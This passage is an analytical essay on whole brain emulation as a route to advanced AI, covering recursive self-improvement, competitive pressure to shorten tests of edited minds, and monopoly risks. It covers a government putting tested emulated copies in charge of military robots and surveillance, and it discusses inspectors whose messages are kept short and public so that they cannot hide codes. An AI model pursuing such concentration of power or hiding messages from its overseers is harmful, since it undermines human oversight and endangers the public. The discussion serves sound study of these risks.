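In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon presents joint work with Shulman that reaches a different conclusion. She argues that emulation is "not a stable state". She compares the brain to "spaghetti code", a program so tangled that changing one part upsets others. But evolution improved brains by trying variations, and she thinks experimenters could do the same with both biological changes and education, then copy whatever worked to all their hardware at once. She also warns that edited brains could quickly become inhuman. Emulated researchers could also design an artificial intelligence that isn't based on the brain, and do so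 sooner than human researchers would.

Salamon saw this speed as an opportunity to be careful. The United States built a nuclear bomb four years before any other country. If a project had a four-year lead in emulation and a speed-up of 1,000, it would have 4,000 subjective years to plan precautions. This estimate holds for planning, but much less well for testing. With an H of a million emulation-years per calendar year, each round of ten-year tests on 100,000 copies would take one calendar year, so a four-year lead would allow four rounds.

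Mennen expected his proposed evolutionary search to be slow for the emulations themselves, because the only known way to measure a brain's ability is to let it attempt difficult problems, which takes a long time. If each generation needs ten subjective years, a hundred generations take a thousand. At a speed-up of 1,000, and with enough hardware, that is one calendar year. A person would see a new generation every three or four days, but an unedited emulation running at the same speed would have ten subjective years to study each one. Mennen therefore thought emulations would be better placed than people to supervise the process.

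Chalmers doubts that emulation alone leads to greater intelligence, because making an emulation more accurate only makes it more like the person being copied. Researchers who build a mind by machine learning can usually improve their learning method and run it again, but once a copy is perfect, better copying can't improve it. He allows that emulations might still help researchers reach greater intelligence sooner by working in large, fast groups, by accepting modifications, or by teaching researchers how thinking works.

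He also points out that every forecast of runaway improvement relies on an assumption he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in a mind's intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the minds it can design. If a 10 per cent gain allows only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Design skill may also not improve along with other abilities. An emulation with a better memory might learn Portuguese in a month and still not know which synapses to change.

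Yudkowsky has argued that artificial intelligence could improve itself extremely rapidly, but in 2008 he described emulations as people in silicon instead of carbon, whose brains would be difficult to modify. His 2013 paper offers a useful way to state the disagreement. In a pile of uranium, each neutron that splits an atom releases others, and k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. For self-modification, k is the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes it possible to find in the next round. If k is 0.5, the first improvement leads to about one more in total, and if k is 0.9, it leads to nine more. If k is above 1, improvements multiply for as long as it stays there.

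The length of a round still matters when k is above 1. If k is 1.1, the number of improvements found per round doubles about every seven rounds. That takes roughly nine months if a round lasts five weeks, but more than seven years if a round lasts a year. Yudkowsky describes how the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, doubled in strength every two minutes, slowly enough for the physicists to control it. It was this slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge after a delay. Without that delay, a reaction with the same k would have doubled every tenth of a second. Long tests could slow self-modification in a similar way if editors waited for the results.

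These writers mostly agree that rounds of editing could be quick once hardware is plentiful. They disagree about whether some feasible edits would improve an emulation, and about how much each success helps with the next. Hanson thinks the easy edits would run out early. Salamon, Shulman and Mennen think a large enough search would keep finding more, and Chalmers leaves the question open.

The evidence favours Hanson's view for the first emulations. The mice with extra NR2B show that a single change can help, but nobody has shown that a series of such changes keeps helping, let alone that each makes the next easier to find. His view is weaker over longer periods because it depends on continued ignorance of the brain, which millions of emulated neuroscientists would soon reduce.

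### How much hardware would be waiting

Sandberg and Shulman's talk was mainly about artificial intelligence, but *Why early singularities are softer* notes that the argument also applies to emulation. If computing power is the last obstacle, the first emulation will need nearly all the hardware its makers can afford, so they won't be able to run many copies, and progress will have to wait for more computers. If neuroscience is the last obstacle, hardware will have kept improving while the science caught up. If the price of computing halves every two years and the science arrives 20 years after the hardware became affordable, the makers could run about 1,000 copies for what one would have cost 20 years earlier.

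If experimental data is the main barrier to emulation, as Zanichelli and colleagues concluded, many more emulations may quickly follow the first. But a human emulation needs so much memory that all the AI chips in the world today would run only a couple of thousand, which suggests the others might come more slowly. Both obstacles are large now, and it isn't clear which will be overcome last.

Hanson and Shulman also disagreed about whether the first successful project could keep its advantage. Shulman thought it could use its own cheap emulated engineers to make emulations cheaper. A government could supply the hardware from the nation's data centres, and a private company could quietly earn the money, for example by selling books and computer games written by its emulations. Hanson replied that an hour of emulated work costs its owner whatever a customer would have paid for it. If customers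 pay $100 for an hour that costs $10 to produce, the owner gives up $100 by using that hour for research, which is the same amount a rival would pay to rent it.

Hanson's reply holds once emulated labour is on the open market. Before then, a project that keeps its method secret has no customers to lose and no rivals using its workers, so its research really does cost $10 an hour. How long that would last depends on secrecy, and Hanson expected information to leak and the leader to be barely more than a year ahead.

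### Competition and short tests

A one-year lead would leave little time for ten-year tests. Hanson expected dozens of groups to enter the race once a project with a 1 per cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. James Miller, an economist who contributed to Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, feared that the United States and China would fall into a prisoner's dilemma. Both would prefer that everyone went slowly, but whatever the other did, each would do better by taking large risks.

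The same pressure would apply to edits. Suppose two companies can each run a million subjective years of emulation per calendar year. Both test every edit on 100,000 copies, one for ten subjective years and the other for one, and each round of testing and editing raises output by 5 per cent. After a calendar year, the careful company has completed one round and raised its output by 5 per cent, while the hasty company has completed ten and raised its output by 63 per cent.

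Now suppose that 4 per cent of the edits contain a slow fault. The one-year test misses most of these, and the hasty company has about a 30 per cent chance of adopting at least one faulty edit, compared with 1 per cent for the careful company. But if the hasty company's workers run at human speed, a typical fault takes about five calendar years to appear, and the careful company could be bankrupt by then. Customers might pay extra for workers who had been tested for longer, as airlines do for proven engines, but only if they could check the claim and expected to employ the workers long enough for slow faults to matter.

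A country could set a minimum length for tests, but Shulman doubts that one country could do so alone. If its economy doubled every two months while a less regulated rival's doubled every month, the rival's economy would be 64 times as large after a year, assuming they started out equal. The careful country might then abandon its rules or lose the power to defend itself.

Hanson thought that this kind of reasoning could itself cause a war, because if every government believes that any advantage is decisive, each will treat the others as enemies. He compared emulation to other technologies that lower costs, which he said firms and nations usually adopt because they profit from them. Shulman answered that he wasn't predicting inevitable conflict, and that he preferred treaties backed by inspection to trusting whoever was in the lead. Some competition to shorten tests seems likely even if Hanson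 is right about war, because companies already hurry products to market in peacetime.

### Who goes first, and who sets the pace

The first people to be emulated may be unusually willing to take risks, because early scanning would destroy the brain and might well fail. If 10 per cent of people were such risk-takers, and they were 20 times as likely as others to volunteer, they would make up about 69 per cent of the volunteers. Mennen worried that such people, like those willing to run his evolutionary search, would be less careful about editing themselves.

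Copying would make this more serious. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people, so the temperament of a few early volunteers could shape the habits of billions of emulations. Some selection might favor more cautious people. Mennen noted that people who are enthusiastic about uploading are often worried about the dangers of new technology. One of his readers suggested scanning people who had arranged to have their brains preserved after death, since they would be giving up much less. Projects would also choose whom to scan, and Hanson thought a commercial project would mainly look for sanity and the ability to earn high wages.

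Mennen thought strict regulation or a monopoly would be better than free access to the technology. An owner without competitors could run ten-year tests, leave long gaps between generations, and turn away reckless volunteers. It could also share one set of results so that every company didn't have to repeat the same experiments on new test copies.

The obvious danger comes from whoever owns the emulations. In 2008 Shulman described how a government might scan a few loyal experts, test copies of them exhaustively, and put the copies in charge of military robots and surveillance. The government would then be safe from rebellion by its own people. Hanson said one could imagine a Stalin running such a project, and called it "not a pretty sight". Shulman replied that social democrats or libertarians might also run one if they feared what would happen without it. Their motives would not remove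 the danger, since people who take absolute power to prevent a disaster don't always give it back.

A monopoly also makes mistakes harder to notice. If ten independent groups adopt different edits and one slowly goes mad, the other nine can notice. If everyone descends from the same edited emulation, a fault that gets through the tests affects all of them, and the only minds left for comparison are any unedited copies the owner has kept.

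In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubted that large groups of copies would stay as united as Shulman expected. Evolution and human organisations have produced close agreement on values in small groups but much less in large ones. If a group keeps its values uniform by running only short-lived copies of a single emulation, it loses much of what those copies learn, because there may be no easy way to merge an accountant's training and a surgeon's into one mind. The single copy that performs best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. A monopoly run this way might therefore be stable but slow to improve, which some of its supporters would consider an advantage. Hanson thought that property rights and contracts would provide most of the benefits of cooperation with fewer drawbacks.

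Shulman's proposal for inspection is more attractive than having a single owner. Each country would supply copies of an emulation it trusted, and joint teams of these copies would search every country's computers for treaty violations. The inspectors' messages to the outside would be short and public, so that they couldn't hide codes in them. Operators would regularly return the inspectors to a saved state, so no country would have to fear that they would take its secrets home. Such a treaty could set a minimum test length without putting one government in control. But the countries would have to agree on it before anyone had trustworthy emulated inspectors, when the leading country would also have the most to gain by refusing.

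### Whether AI would come first

These forecasts mostly assume that emulations would be, or would soon become, the most capable minds available. In 2016 Hanson estimated from past progress that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived. That now looks very unlikely. Schons expects the first human emulation by the late 2040s at the earliest, while the 2026 assessment that estimated the hardware forecasts AI with general human-level ability within 20 years, and probably within five to ten.

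The same assessment suggests that Schons's date may be for an emulation whose connection strengths stay fixed, which is less than the arguments about self-modification need. Such an emulation could hold a thought for seconds or minutes but couldn't form new memories. An editor couldn't give it a ten-year test, because nothing in it would change over ten years except through faults in the simulation.

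Emulation research may also help AI arrive first. Salamon points out that faster computers, better brain imaging and better models of neurons would all help people build brain-like AI. Such an AI requires only the brain's general methods, while an emulation also requires the details of one person's brain. She was unsure whether extra funding would speed up emulation more than AI. The 2026 assessment is more pessimistic, and estimates that spending $100 million before human-level AI arrives would bring emulation forward by about nine days.

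Highly capable AI could then help to build emulations, but according to the assessment this would take at least about six months after human-level AI, and more likely over a year. Much of that time would go into physical work. Scanning one human brain within a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and a staff of 1,000 to 2,000, or equivalent robots. Preparing the tissue takes several weeks regardless of how much equipment is available, and a careful project would scan and emulate several mice first.

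Emulations that arrived this late would probably not compete well for work. With hardware at about $40,000 per hour, an hour of an emulation's thought would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a skilled person's, and AI would presumably be cheaper than the person. Hanson's shortcuts could reduce that cost a great deal. But an AI designer would not need to preserve anyone's memories or sense of smell, so an emulation would probably still cost more than an AI. AI would also be easier to improve, since its designers can choose a structure they know how to change.

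If AI comes first, emulations might still change quickly, but they probably wouldn't work out how to do it themselves. An AI that understood the brain better than neuroscientists do could propose edits that were much more likely to work. If one edit in ten helped instead of one in a thousand, an editor would need far fewer test copies and would damage far fewer of them. The long tests would still be needed, unless the AI could predict how an edited mind would develop over ten years without running it in enough detail to count as another copy.

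The commercial pressure to hurry might also be weaker. An employer has little reason to push a risky edit on emulated workers if a cheaper AI does the job, and someone who became an emulation to go on living could wait for a ten-year test. But she would depend on others for computing power that she couldn't earn by working.

The older forecasts would apply again if governments halted the development of more capable AI until emulations were ready and affordable. The 2026 assessment puts the chance that countries agree on such a halt and that emulations help make the later transition safer at about 1 per cent.
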